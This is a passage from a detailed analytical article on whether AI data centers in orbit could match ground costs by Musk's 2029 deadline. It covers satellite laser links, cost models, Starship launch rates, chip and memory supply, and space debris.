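The faster lasers in the last row come from the Suncatcher paper. Equipment from ground data centers could carry about 10 terabits per second between satellites, but it needs hundreds of times more light at the receiver than ordinary satellite links. The amount of light received falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites have to fly within a few hundred kilometers of each other. At distances of about a kilometer, several beams can run side by side to carry even more data. In a bench test, Google reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction.

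Van Berkel's estimate also depends on the size of each batch, which he puts at a million tokens. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3. At that size, the calculations between updates would take 48 milliseconds, which in theory gives satellites with the faster lasers enough time to send the data. In practice, common methods send the data more than once, and a message takes about 600 microseconds to cross the cube, compared with 4 microseconds on the ground. Even so, slow links seem to be less of an obstacle than van Berkel suggests.

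The formation may be the harder part. Google's example has 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central point, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart, closer than in any existing constellation. Their natural orbits would hold the group together, and the paper estimates that correcting the main source of drift would take little fuel. A formation of 8,000 satellites would need tens of thousands of precisely aimed lasers. If debris hit one satellite, the fragments could destroy its neighbors.

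Answering queries avoids nearly all of this because a single satellite can hold the whole model. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, and a rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. Text also needs little traffic with the ground, since a million tokens per second is about 32 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections carry. NASA has sent data down from low orbit by laser at 200 gigabits per second. Clouds block lasers, but radio would be enough for text. Video and large files would need more bandwidth.

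Inference has a clear advantage over training in orbit once traffic between satellites is counted along with the link to the ground, and Musk expects inference to be most of AI. Not everyone agrees that it is the better fit. Starcloud called its 2024 white paper "Why we should train AI in space", and Turyshev counts long training runs among the suitable jobs because their data can be sent up in advance, though Turyshev considers only the link to the ground.

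### Chips spread across the solar panels

Most designs have separate solar panels, computers and radiators, so they have to carry power to the computers and heat to the radiators. Gaalema and colleagues, of the University of Austin, propose putting all three in one panel. Each panel is 1.7 meters square and less than 7 millimeters thick, with solar cells on the front, chips that use about a kilowatt in the middle and a radiator on the back. A flat, sealed chamber spreads the heat without pumps. Water inside it boils near the chips, condenses on the cooler parts of the panel and seeps back through a wick.

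About 16,000 of these panels would form a sheet 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, which would roll up to fit inside one Starship. The satellite would have 16 megawatts of computing and weigh 150 tons. That is about 110 kilowatts per ton, slightly better than Musk's target. Turyshev's estimates for more conventional designs range from 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton.

The chips would run at about 40°C, because the radiator is as large as the solar array. By the paper's estimates, they would use 4% less energy per token than liquid-cooled chips on the ground and 26% less than chips in an orbital design with coolant at 60°C. Copper links would connect neighboring panels, and a group of 512 panels could run a large language model for 256 users at once. If a panel failed, software would route work around it.

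The weight estimate assumes custom versions of nearly every component, including the chips and the solar cells. It also assumes that a satellite orbiting at 1,000 kilometers never passes through Earth's shadow, but by Turyshev's formula it would spend up to 13 minutes per orbit in the dark for part of the year. Batteries to cover that time at full power would weigh about 44 tons. Without them, the thin panels would cool so fast that the water might start to freeze within about five minutes. A higher orbit would solve the problem but would mean more radiation and a smaller payload. The idea is promising, but a concept study's weight estimate is likely to grow once somebody builds the hardware.

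### How much is proven

Engineers already know how to generate power in orbit and shed tens of kilowatts of heat. Ordinary AI chips can work there, and Google's test suggests that accumulated radiation is unlikely to make them fail within five years.

Much of the rest is engineering work with no obvious physical barrier. It includes lighter panels and radiators, chips that stay efficient when hot, software that moves queries away from satellites in shadow, and enough spare parts to last five years. Doing all of this at 100 kilowatts per ton is difficult because batteries, puncture protection and spares add weight.

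Nobody has run a large number of AI chips in orbit for years without repairs, or flown thousands of satellites in close formation. Only training needs close formation, so the chips' failure rate matters more to Musk's forecast. Running a few satellites with 72 chips each at full load for a year would give a useful first estimate of that rate.

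## When would computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

Computing in orbit probably won't cost less than on the ground by February 2029, the last date in Musk's forecast. In most cost models from 2026, orbit becomes cheaper in the 2030s or later. Cheap launches would close much of the cost gap but not all, because at today's prices the satellite alone costs several times as much per kilowatt as a building on the ground.

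Patel objects that energy is only 10 to 15% of a data center's cost, which limits how much orbit can save. Epoch AI has modeled a 1 GW data center that costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their lifetimes. It draws an average of 0.81 GW from the grid at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. *To Boldly Go*, a cost study for SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), puts private gas power at 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the share to between 9 and 13%. So Patel's range is about right for a site with its own power plant and too high for one on the grid.

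### The price of waiting

Musk told Cheeky Pint that "the availability of energy is the issue", and the cost of idle chips supports that. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) gives a cost of $25,600 for one kilowatt of computing hardware, and Epoch AI estimates $30,000. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price, which covers wear and the return investors expect. A kilowatt of idle chips therefore costs its owner $500 to $600 a month, while the electricity to run them would cost about $50.

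A company can avoid most of that loss by ordering its chips later, losing only the profit it would have made. Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 MW online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, which works out to $4,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt for each year of delay.

A buyer would not pay that much extra for orbit, though, because generating power on site also avoids the wait for a grid connection. Nishball and colleagues put a grid-connected site at $12,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips, and a site with its own generation at $15,000 to $20,000, or roughly $4,000 more. Scarcity can raise the price of computing only until on-site generation becomes profitable, unless turbines, engines, solar panels and batteries all run short at once. Nishball and colleagues also expect chips to be scarcer than powered buildings in 2027. If they are right, few chips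 will sit idle for lack of power, so getting power sooner will be worth little.

### The comparison per kilowatt

Chips cost about the same in orbit and on the ground, so the comparison depends on the other costs. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land, cooling and power equipment for a data center on the ground cost $14,000 per kilowatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites Bernstein analysts who attribute about 4% of a data center's total cost to cooling, or somewhat over $1,000 per kilowatt. Moving to orbit would therefore not save much on cooling, even before counting the cost of the radiators needed there.

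In orbit, the owner pays for the satellite and its launch, replaces both after about five years, and loses any chip that breaks. The launch part is simple:

launch cost per kilowatt = launch price per kilogram ÷ kilowatts per kilogram

Musk assumes 100 kilowatts per ton, so each kilowatt weighs 10 kilograms. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs $2,000.

Musk's cost argument began with solar panels. He priced them at 25 to 30 cents per watt and said they yield five times as much power in orbit as on the ground. On those figures, a steady kilowatt takes 1 kilowatt of panels in orbit and 5 kilowatts on the ground, so orbit saves $1,000 to $1,200. That saving covers the launch of 10 kilograms only if launch costs less than $100 to $120 per kilogram. At the 10 cents per watt that Chinese manufacturers charged abroad in 2025, the saving falls to $400, and launch would have to cost less than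 $40 per kilogram.

Musk's case improves when the costs of batteries and buildings are also included. The table adds 16 hours of batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour, then Epoch AI's $14,000, then makes two deductions. It shows the break-even price at Musk's weight and at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a typical value in Turyshev's range of 34 to 59.

| What the comparison includes | Saving per kilowatt | Break-even at 10 kg per kW | Break-even at 40 kg per kW |
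|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels only | $1,000 to $1,200 | $100 to $120 per kg | $25 to $30 per kg |
| Plus batteries | about $4,300 | $430 | $110 |
| Plus building, cooling and power equipment | about $18,300 | $1,830 | $460 |
| Less an allowance for the satellite's shorter life | about $9,800 | $980 | $245 |
| Less the value of lost chips | about $6,800 | $680 | $170 |

The biggest deduction is for the satellite's shorter life. Nishball and colleagues assume that a data center building lasts 15 years and a satellite five. In Epoch AI's model, $1,000 of building costs $130 a year, while $1,000 of servers, which wear out about as fast as a satellite, costs $240 a year. Each dollar saved on the building therefore pays for about 54 cents of satellite.

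Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6% of the chips in a cluster fail each year in ways that need a person to fix. Without repairs, a satellite's average output over five years would be 7 to 14% lower. That wastes about $3,000 of chips per kilowatt, assuming a warranty would replace the failed chips on the ground.

A ground site that buys its electricity from the grid gives almost the same result as one with panels and batteries. The table leaves out staff, maintenance and property taxes for the ground site, and control rooms and ground stations for the satellites.

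The $6,800 in the last row has to cover both the launch and every part of the satellite except its solar panels, including the radiators, structure, lasers and thrusters. Musk's comparison of panel prices leaves out these parts, which may cost more than the launch.

### What the satellite costs

Nishball and colleagues give a detailed cost estimate for a small orbital data center that draws 30.5 kilowatts and carries 16 Nvidia B300 chips. With today's technology, the satellite would cost $1.5 million and its launch $1.6 million, for a total of $3.1 million. Dividing the launch cost by the launch prices they use gives a weight of roughly a ton, or 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt. At that weight, the satellite itself costs between $1,300 and $1,700 per kilogram.

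If SpaceX met Musk's weight target but built satellites at today's estimated cost per kilogram, they would cost $13,000 to $17,000 per kilowatt, about twice the $6,800 available, even if launch were free. With launch at $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build satellites for about $580 per kilogram, less than half of today's estimate. That doesn't look impossible for a company that already builds thousands of satellites, and a new car costs only around $25 per kilogram. But SpaceX would have to achieve this in addition to making Starship cheap.

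The weight target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt is also demanding. A current ground-based Nvidia rack weighs nearly 1.4 tons and draws about 120 kilowatts, so the rack alone exceeds the target. Van Berkel puts Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, at 2 tons and 100 kilowatts of solar power, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt without an AI rack aboard. The consultancy Bain & Company thinks racks for orbit need to weigh about half as much as current designs while doing more computing.

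If an orbital data center spared its owner a full year of chips sitting idle while waiting for power on the ground, it could cost $6,100 to $7,200 more per kilowatt and still break even, which roughly doubles the budget. But the owner would gain this only once. The satellite needs replacing every five years, and by the first replacement a ground site would have had power for years.

### Launch prices now and with Starship

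Estimates of today's launch cost per kilogram differ by a factor of more than five, partly because some measure what customers pay and others what SpaceX spends. Turyshev's comparison implies a public price of about $3,400 per kilogram for a dedicated flight on Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket today. Nishball and colleagues use $1,400 to $1,800. Bain's figure of about $600 makes sense only as SpaceX's own cost. That is the relevant number if SpaceX launches its own satellites, although it then can't sell those flights to customers.

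Forethought estimates Starship's cost per kilogram by dividing the cost of a flight by the payload. It assumes that the booster costs $60 million to build and the upper stage $30 million. If each flies ten times, that comes to $9 million per flight. Operations add $5 million, for a total of $14 million, and dividing by 150 tons gives $93 per kilogram. The table shows other cases calculated the same way.

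| Rocket | Price or cost per kg | Launch per kW at 10 kg | Launch per kW at 40 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, public price | about $3,400 | $34,000 | $136,000 |
| Falcon 9, Nishball and colleagues | $1,400 to $1,800 | $14,000 to $18,000 | $56,000 to $72,000 |
| Falcon 9, Bain | about $600 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Starship, nothing reused | $475 | $4,750 | $19,000 |
| Starship, booster flies 10 times | $228 | $2,280 | $9,120 |
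| Starship, both stages fly 10 times | $93 | $930 | $3,720 |
| Starship, both stages fly 25 times | $51 | $510 | $2,040 |
| Starship, both stages fly 100 times | $19 | $190 | $760 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, estimating costs of at most $60 per kilogram if SpaceX uses the components ten times and $15 if it uses them 100 times. With ten uses, they estimate that other companies would still pay less than $250 per kilogram if SpaceX kept a 75% profit margin.

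Most of the savings from reusing a ship come in its first ten flights. Flying each ship ten times instead of once cuts the launch cost from $228 to $93 per kilogram, which is less than $1,000 per kilowatt at the satellite weight Musk assumes. Going from ten flights to 100 saves only another $740 per kilowatt. Musk needs a ship that SpaceX can reuse cheaply, and he needs it soon, but he doesn't need the hundredfold fall in launch costs that he talked about at Davos.

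### The models of 2026

Several groups have published full comparisons. Those that separate the chips from everything else show how wide the disagreement is.

| Estimate | Orbit per kW, without chips | Ground per kW, without chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, today's technology | $102,000 | $14,000 |
| Futurum Group | $75,000 | $17,000 |
| McCalip | $42,400 | about $15,000 |
| Forethought, launch at $250 per kg | $22,600 | $11,200 to $16,900 |
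| Forethought, launch at $100 per kg | $9,400 | $11,200 to $16,900 |
| Forethought, launch at $50 per kg | $4,700 | $11,200 to $16,900 |

The Forethought rows cover five years of ownership, including electricity on the ground, and spread the cost of ground buildings over 20 years. The other rows show purchase costs. An online calculator by space engineer Andrew McCalip, described in Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, puts 1 GW in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground. That implies a ground cost near $15 billion, so McCalip seems to have left out the chips.

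Launch costs explain only part of the range. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the satellite alone would cost $49,000 per kilowatt, while Forethought's middle case allows $9,400 per kilowatt for the satellite, the launch and the extra hardware to make up for failed chips. Forethought assumes equipment 17% lighter than on the ground and radiators 13 times lighter per unit of power than those on the International Space Station. It acknowledges that nobody has flown such radiators. But its assumption that 9% of chips fail permanently each year looks too pessimistic, because it takes that rate from Meta's training run, where many faults cleared after a restart.

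Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* argues that the gap is closing because Nvidia's future systems may cost $100 billion per gigawatt on the ground, or $100,000 per kilowatt. This is a poor comparison, since that figure appears to include the chips and the $75,000 per kilowatt for orbit does not. More expensive chips would make the satellite a smaller share of the total cost, but they would also make each failure that can't be repaired more expensive. If the chips cost $80,000 per kilowatt, losing a tenth of their output would waste $8,000 per kilowatt, more than the whole budget in the break-even example.

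Turyshev asks how much launch and construction together can cost per kilogram. Ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt in his survey of industry figures, so at 40 kilograms per kilowatt the limit is $250 to $1,000. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25. He then adjusts for satellites that fail early, multiplying the cost by

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

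where λ is the share of satellites that fail per year and T is the planned life in years. If 10% fail each year of a five-year mission, the multiplier is 1.27, and the limit falls to between about $200 and $790. Turyshev's limit leaves out the electricity bill on the ground, which is unfair to orbit. It also treats a building and a satellite as if they were meant to last equally long, which is a larger error in the other direction.

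Turyshev's multiplier rises to 1.93 if chips on the ground improve by 20% a year, because the chips in orbit go out of date. Most of that increase should not count against orbit, since chips in a ground data center go out of date too. But an owner on the ground can put new chips in the old building, while a satellite's panels and radiators burn up with its old chips.

Van Berkel is more favorable to orbit, at least for inference. He calculates that launching 1 GW at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion for a ground data center. But he assumes Musk's weight target is met and leaves out the cost of building the satellites. His ground figures also look wrong. His table, which cites Epoch AI, puts buildings, cooling and electrical equipment at $26 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's own figure is $14 billion, so the table makes the possible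 saving look much bigger than it is.

Two consultancies compare total costs, chips included. BCG estimates that computing in orbit would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground over 20 years. Launch is about a fifth of the orbital total, so even with free launches, orbit would cost at least twice as much. If launch costs fall by two-thirds and satellites become half as heavy, BCG expects orbit to cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much, depending on how many satellites fail. In its best case, which assumes Starship achieves everything promised for it, orbit would still cost 1.1 times as much.

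Bain estimates that computing in orbit now costs only 50% more than on the ground, but its launch figures are inconsistent. It says that at $600 per kilogram, launching a 100 MW system would cost more than the computing hardware. It also says that 1 GW would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights carrying 23 tons each. At $600 per kilogram, launching that mass would cost about $14,000 per kilowatt, roughly half the price of the hardware.

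### Who expects it when

| Forecast | When orbit matches the ground | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | August 2028 to February 2029 | Cheap access to space, 100 kW per ton |
| Forethought | 2029 to 2031 | Starship on schedule, launch near $100 per kg |
| Bain | Mid-2030s | Launch at $50 to $100 per kg |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | About 2035, for launch against electricity only | Launch at $200 per kg |
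| Nishball and colleagues | About 2040 | Launch near $250 per kg, much cheaper radiators and panels |
| BCG | Not in the next ten years | 1.1 times the ground cost at best |

Google based its date on SpaceX's past launch prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. If that continues, which would take some 180 Starship flights a year, the price will fall below $200 by about 2035. With 70% fewer flights, it would fall to $300. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like Starlink's would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life, while US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt each year for electricity. The researchers say this isn't a full economic analysis. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so full parity would come after 2035 unless launch prices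 fall further.

Musk expects Starship to cut launch costs faster than that history suggests. If SpaceX soon flies each ship ten times, launch costs will be well below Google's threshold years before 2035. His expectation about Starship accounts for most of the difference between his date and Google's. It is reasonable to disagree about this, since SpaceX's price fell abruptly when it introduced Falcon 9 and again with Falcon Heavy.

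Nishball and colleagues also ran what they call the "Elon Musk case", in which new data center capacity on Earth peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. In that case, the cost of computing in orbit nearly matches the cost on the ground by the early 2030s, partly because building on the ground becomes so expensive. That is a few years later than Musk forecast, even with his premise about power. Without that premise, orbit would still cost about 30% more in the early 2030s, though some buyers might accept that.

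Starcloud is also at the optimistic end. According to van Berkel, the company promised in its 2024 white paper cheap solar energy, lower cooling costs and almost unlimited room to grow. Forethought, which is more favorable to orbital computing than most, judged Starcloud's cost estimates too optimistic.

The experts interviewed for the Fortune article *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) mostly doubt Musk's timeline. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's engine at SpaceX and now runs Portal Space Systems, expects it to take at least three to five years to get something "actually working properly", with mass production after 2030. Josep Miquel Jornet, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, thinks a handful of satellites amounting to a tiny data center might be possible in two or three years. Kathleen Curlee, an analyst at Georgetown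 University, doubts that even 2030 or 2035 is realistic.

These objections mainly concern the schedule and the scale, and a handful of satellites could in principle be cheap. In practice, cost depends on scale, because SpaceX can lower the cost per kilogram to a few hundred dollars only by building satellites in large numbers. For that reason alone, Thornburg's timetable would rule out Musk's date, although he also said that "you shouldn't bet against Elon".

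SpaceX was more careful in its stock market filing in May. Van Berkel quotes its warning that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". But Space4Peace reports that the head of compute at Musk's xAI has bet a counterpart at Anthropic that 1% of the world's computing will be in orbit by 2028.

SpaceX could help win that bet without making computing in orbit cheap. Forethought points out that the company has good reason to run orbital data centers at a loss at first, to secure the market while it has the only low-cost heavy rocket. A low rental price in early 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that Musk was right about cost. It would also be too early to know how long the satellites last. If the first ones launch in late 2027, they will be little more than a year old at his deadline. At Musk's figure for their weight and a launch price of $100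 per kilogram, a lifetime of three years instead of five would add far more to the cost per year of computing than any likely reduction in launch costs would save.

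## How many rockets, satellites and chips would the plan take?

Musk assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, so SpaceX would have to put a million tons into orbit each year to launch 100 GW. In the interview, Patel converted this into about 10,000 Starship flights a year, and Musk agreed. That works out to 100 tons per flight and a launch every 53 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for Musk's other targets, using 120-kilowatt satellites like AI1.

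| Computing launched per year | Mass | Flights | Time between flights | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW (hoped for by end of 2027) | 10,000 tons | 100 | 3.7 days | 8,300 |
| 10 GW (end of 2028) | 100,000 tons | 1,000 | 9 hours | 83,000 |
| 100 GW (2030) | 1 million tons | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 833,000 |
| 300 GW ("a few hundred", 2031) | 3 million tons | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 2.5 million |
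| 1 TW (Musk's limit for launches from Earth) | 10 million tons | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 8.3 million |

Van Berkel assumes 200 tons per flight, which would halve the number of flights needed at 100 tons. Satellites that weigh more per kilowatt would more than double that number. At the 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton that Turyshev estimates for conventional designs, 100 GW would take 34,000 to 59,000 flights of 100 tons.

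### Are 30 ships enough?

Musk told Cheeky Pint that SpaceX could probably make 10,000 flights a year with 20 or 30 ships if each flew every 30 hours. At that rate, each ship would make 292 flights a year, so SpaceX would need 35 ships. Thirty ships would make only 8,760 flights, and 20 ships would each have to fly every 17.5 hours to reach 10,000.

A ship can't land until Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its path. The one ship that has returned from orbit to its launch site took 22.5 hours. On a 30-hour schedule, that would leave 7.5 hours to inspect, refuel and reload it. Some orbits would allow a quicker return.

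How many flights each ship lasts matters more than the size of the fleet. At 10,000 flights a year, SpaceX would have to build 100 ships a year if each lasts 100 flights, or 1,000 a year, nearly three a day, if each lasts ten. Starship has 39 engines, 33 on the booster and six on the ship, so SpaceX would also need 3,900 to 39,000 new engines a year if boosters last as long as ships. Musk said SpaceX would build more than 30 ships.

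The flights also can't be spread evenly through the day if the satellites are going to a dawn-dusk orbit. A rocket can reach that orbit efficiently only when its launch site passes beneath the orbit, about twice a day. If SpaceX accepted launches up to an hour early or late, it would have about four hours a day for 27 flights, or one every nine minutes. It could divide the flights among several sites, or use other orbits where the satellites would spend more time in Earth's shadow.

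### Starship's record so far

SpaceX has launched Starship 15 times since 2023, including four times in 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital. The 14th reached orbit on 28 September, even though one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). The 15th lifted off on 13 November, and the next day the launch tower in Texas caught a returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that each of the two orbital flights deployed 26 Starlink V3 satellites. At roughly 2 tons per satellite, Starship has so far delivered about 100 tons to orbit in total, which is the amount Musk's plan needs each flight to carry.

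| | By early December 2026 | Needed for 100 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 4 | 10,000 |
| Payload per orbital flight | About 50 tons | 100 tons |
| Total payload delivered to orbit | About 100 tons | 1 million tons a year |
| Ships caught | 1 | About 27 a day |
| Flights by a reused ship | None | Nearly all |
| Flights with environmental approval | 146 a year | 10,000 a year |

Boosters have a longer record of reuse. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reports that SpaceX had caught three and flown two of them again, but all three were an older version. On the November flight, the booster landed in the sea after a fuel-system alarm, according to Cosmic Log's *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time* (2026). SpaceX has therefore never recovered both stages from one flight.

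The November catch still matters a great deal for cost, because most of the savings from reusing ships come within the first ten flights. But it is much weaker evidence that SpaceX can fly often enough. To get from four flights in 2026 to 10,000 in 2030, SpaceX would have to increase the number sevenfold every year. Its smaller Falcon 9 took 15 years from its first flight in 2010 to reach 12 to 16 launches a month. In 2023 SpaceX carried about 1,200 tons to orbit, roughly 0.1% of what the plan needs each year.

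SpaceX would also need many more approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, completed environmental reviews for 25 Starship flights a year in Texas (*SpaceX gets FAA approval for 25 Starship launches per year*, 2025). In January 2026 it approved 44 more from a pad at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. A third site, also in Florida, brings the total to 146 a year (NASASpaceflight, *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*, 2026). The FAA says a completed review doesn't guarantee a license, which also depends on safety and insurance requirements.

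If SpaceX used all 146 flights for AI satellites, it could launch about 1.5 GW a year. That would meet Musk's target for 2027 but not the 10 GW he hopes for in 2028. Starlink and NASA's Moon missions also need some of those flights. SpaceX is planning another site in Louisiana.

### A satellite every 38 seconds

Building 833,000 satellites a year means finishing one every 38 seconds. SpaceX has launched about 13,000 Starlink satellites since 2018, so the plan calls for 64 times that many every year. In January SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, enough for 14 months at this rate.

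The number of satellites is less outlandish by the standards of a car factory than by those of a rocket company. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, and a car weighs more than the 1.2 tons that a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh under Musk's target. But each satellite would have to carry a full rack of AI chips, about 350 square meters of solar panels and perhaps 150 square meters of radiator. Each Starship would have to hold 83 of these satellites, compared with 26 Starlinks on the flights so far, so it may run out of room before it reaches its weight limit.

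### Chips and memory

Musk estimated that 100 GW would take 100 million chips, each drawing a kilowatt and as large as a standard machine can print in one exposure. Current hardware gives a similar number. At 72 GB300s per satellite, 833,000 satellites would need 60 million GB300s. Each GB300 contains two pieces of silicon of about that size, for a total of 120 million pieces.

That is far more than the industry makes today. Based on Epoch AI's figures and recent trends, the AI chips added worldwide in 2026 should draw 10 to 12 GW, not counting cooling, networking or other equipment. Sixty million GB300s would draw 84 GW, seven to nine times as much. If the trend continued until 2030, SpaceX would need between 44% and 83% of the AI chips made that year.

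Patel suggested that the plan would take "millions of wafers a month", and Musk replied that it could be more than a million. A wafer is the silicon disc, usually 30 centimeters across, on which factories print chips. A million a month is several times what the processors alone would need. About 60 of the largest chips fit on a wafer, so making 100 million chips a year would take 140,000 wafers a month if every chip works and 280,000 if half do.

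Memory accounts for the rest. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, made of 96 small chips stacked in layers, so 60 million GB300s a year would need nearly 6 billion memory chips. At about 500 chips per wafer, that is almost a million wafers a month, even if no chips are defective. The world's makers of this type of memory, called DRAM, process very roughly 2 million wafers a month for all uses, including phones and laptops, so Musk was right to call memory his biggest concern.

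To supply the chips, Musk planned to build the TeraFab, which he said would have to make processors and memory and package them together. He planned to start with a small factory, make his mistakes there, and then build a large one. He would at first use equipment from the same few suppliers as other chipmakers, such as the Dutch company ASML, and later modify the machines to work faster. The small factory was not finished in February 2026.

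Musk also said a new chip factory takes five years to reach high-volume production with few defects. Even if SpaceX had started on the day of the interview, the TeraFab would reach that point in February 2031, too late for his goal of 100 GW by 2030. Most of the chips would therefore have to come from existing manufacturers. Musk said he had offered to buy all the output of any new factories TSMC, Samsung and Micron build, and that they were already expanding as fast as they could. He thought their caution was reasonable, since memory makers have been through about ten booms and busts.

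### Solar cells

SpaceX's goal of 100 GW of solar cells a year would be enough for its launch goal. Cells in orbit produce 36% more than their rated power, so generating 100 GW there takes cells rated at about 74 GW. Spare capacity for wear raises the total to between 77 and 98 GW. The panels would cover 250 to 300 square kilometers.

Musk wants to make the solar cells starting from raw materials. He expects cells for space to be cheaper than those for the ground, since they need little glass and no heavy frames to survive the weather. He is right about the glass and frames, but the cells would still have to withstand radiation and thousands of rapid temperature changes.

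Tesla has its own goal of 100 GW a year, so the two companies together aim for 200 GW. The world installed 647 GW of solar panels in 2025, mostly from Chinese factories, while US factories could make only a few gigawatts of cells. Solar cells look like an easier target than chips or rocket flights. China has shown that production on this scale is possible, but reaching it in the United States by 2030 would be extraordinarily fast.

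### Which shortages orbit removes

Anyone who can make 60 million AI chips a year can also run them on Earth. The table compares what running them in orbit and on Earth would require each year. The figures for solar power on the ground assume a 25% capacity factor, 16 hours of batteries and Google's 9% overhead for cooling and other equipment.

| | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 60 million | 60 million, plus spares |
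| Fast memory | 17 billion gigabytes | The same, plus spares |
| Power from gas or the grid | 145 to 180 GW of capacity | None |
| Or solar panels | About 440 GW | 77 to 98 GW |
| Batteries for solar | About 1,700 GWh | Few or none |
| Cooling | Ordinary cooling plants | About 125 square kilometers of radiators |
| Rocket flights | None | 10,000 |

Moving AI to orbit would remove the need for turbines, large transformers and grid connections, and cut the number of solar cells needed by more than three-quarters. It would not increase the supply of chips or memory, and it would require rockets, launch sites, radiators and lasers in quantities nobody has ever made. Rocket production may also face some of the same limits as turbine production, because rocket engines use some of the same alloys and casting furnaces as turbine blades.

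Musk's case for orbit is strongest at this scale. The IEA expects the world to add about 126 GW of steady electricity supply a year for all purposes, and 60 million new GB300s a year would need about 109 GW, most of that increase. But powering them on Earth becomes a problem only if somebody can make that many chips, and Musk himself expects chips to be the limit three to four years after the interview.

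Using solar cells in orbit makes sense if they are scarce, because each produces about five times as much electricity there. But if chips are scarce, it makes more sense to keep them on the ground, where a technician can fix failures that would otherwise reduce their output by 7 to 14% over five years. That loss is small compared with leaving a chip unpowered, so orbit can still be the better choice while power is scarcer than chips. Once chips become the limit, as Musk predicts, much of that advantage disappears.

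Van Berkel also cites an investment forecast in which the world adds well under 100 GW of AI data centers in 2030. If power demand continues on its trends since 2025, the world would add more than that, so the forecast doesn't rule out enough demand for Musk's plan. But it does mean the plan depends on growth continuing at close to its recent pace.

### Fuel, and the Moon

Musk thinks fuel supply would become a problem at about 1 TW a year. A Starship burns very roughly 1,100 tons of methane per flight, so 10,000 flights would use 11 million tons, or about 1.5% of US natural gas production. The 100,000 flights needed to launch 1 TW would use 15%, which supports his estimate. Burned in efficient power plants, the methane for 10,000 flights would generate about 10 GW for a year. The satellites launched on those flights would supply 100 GW for five years, or about 50 times as much energy.

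To go beyond a terawatt a year, Musk wants to build satellites on the Moon and launch them at 2.5 kilometers per second with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher. Lunar soil contains silicon for solar cells and aluminum for radiators, and he would bring the chips from Earth, at least at first. He spoke of launching up to 10 billion tons a year, enough for a million gigawatts at his usual 100 kilowatts per ton. Accelerating that mass would take about 1 TW of continuous power, twice the average electricity use of the United States, even with a perfectly efficient launcher. The plan would also need about a trillion one-kilowatt chips a year. NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship as early as 2028, and a lunar satellite industry would come too long after that to affect any of Musk's dated forecasts.

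### Debris, light and pollution

More than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across are already in low orbit, according to a European Space Agency count cited in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026). They can hit a satellite at about 10 kilometers per second. At that speed, a 1-kilogram piece carries about 50 million joules of energy. Fragments from one collision can cause more collisions, a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome.

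A year's worth of Musk's satellites would have nearly 300 times the solar panel area of all the Starlinks now in operation, which would give them far more chances of being hit. If SpaceX lost control of 1% of them, it would leave 8,300 dead satellites in orbit every year, almost as many as there are working Starlinks today. At about 550 kilometers, air resistance brings dead satellites down within several years. Above 1,000 kilometers they can stay up for centuries, and that range includes the best orbits for sunlight, which never pass through Earth's shadow and begin at about 1,400 kilometers.

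Marcy also warns about the night sky, but the calculation is for solar arrays 4 kilometers wide, each powering a 5 GW data center. They would look nearly as wide as the Moon and several times brighter than Venus. At orbital speed, each array would pass in front of a star in about half a second, not the seconds or even minutes Marcy gives.

SpaceX's satellites would be much smaller. If brightness scales with panel area, as in Marcy's method, AI1 would be about 3.4 times as bright as a current Starlink at the same height, just bright enough to see without a telescope in a dark sky. At 1,000 kilometers, AI1 would look roughly the same brightness as a current Starlink in its lower orbit.

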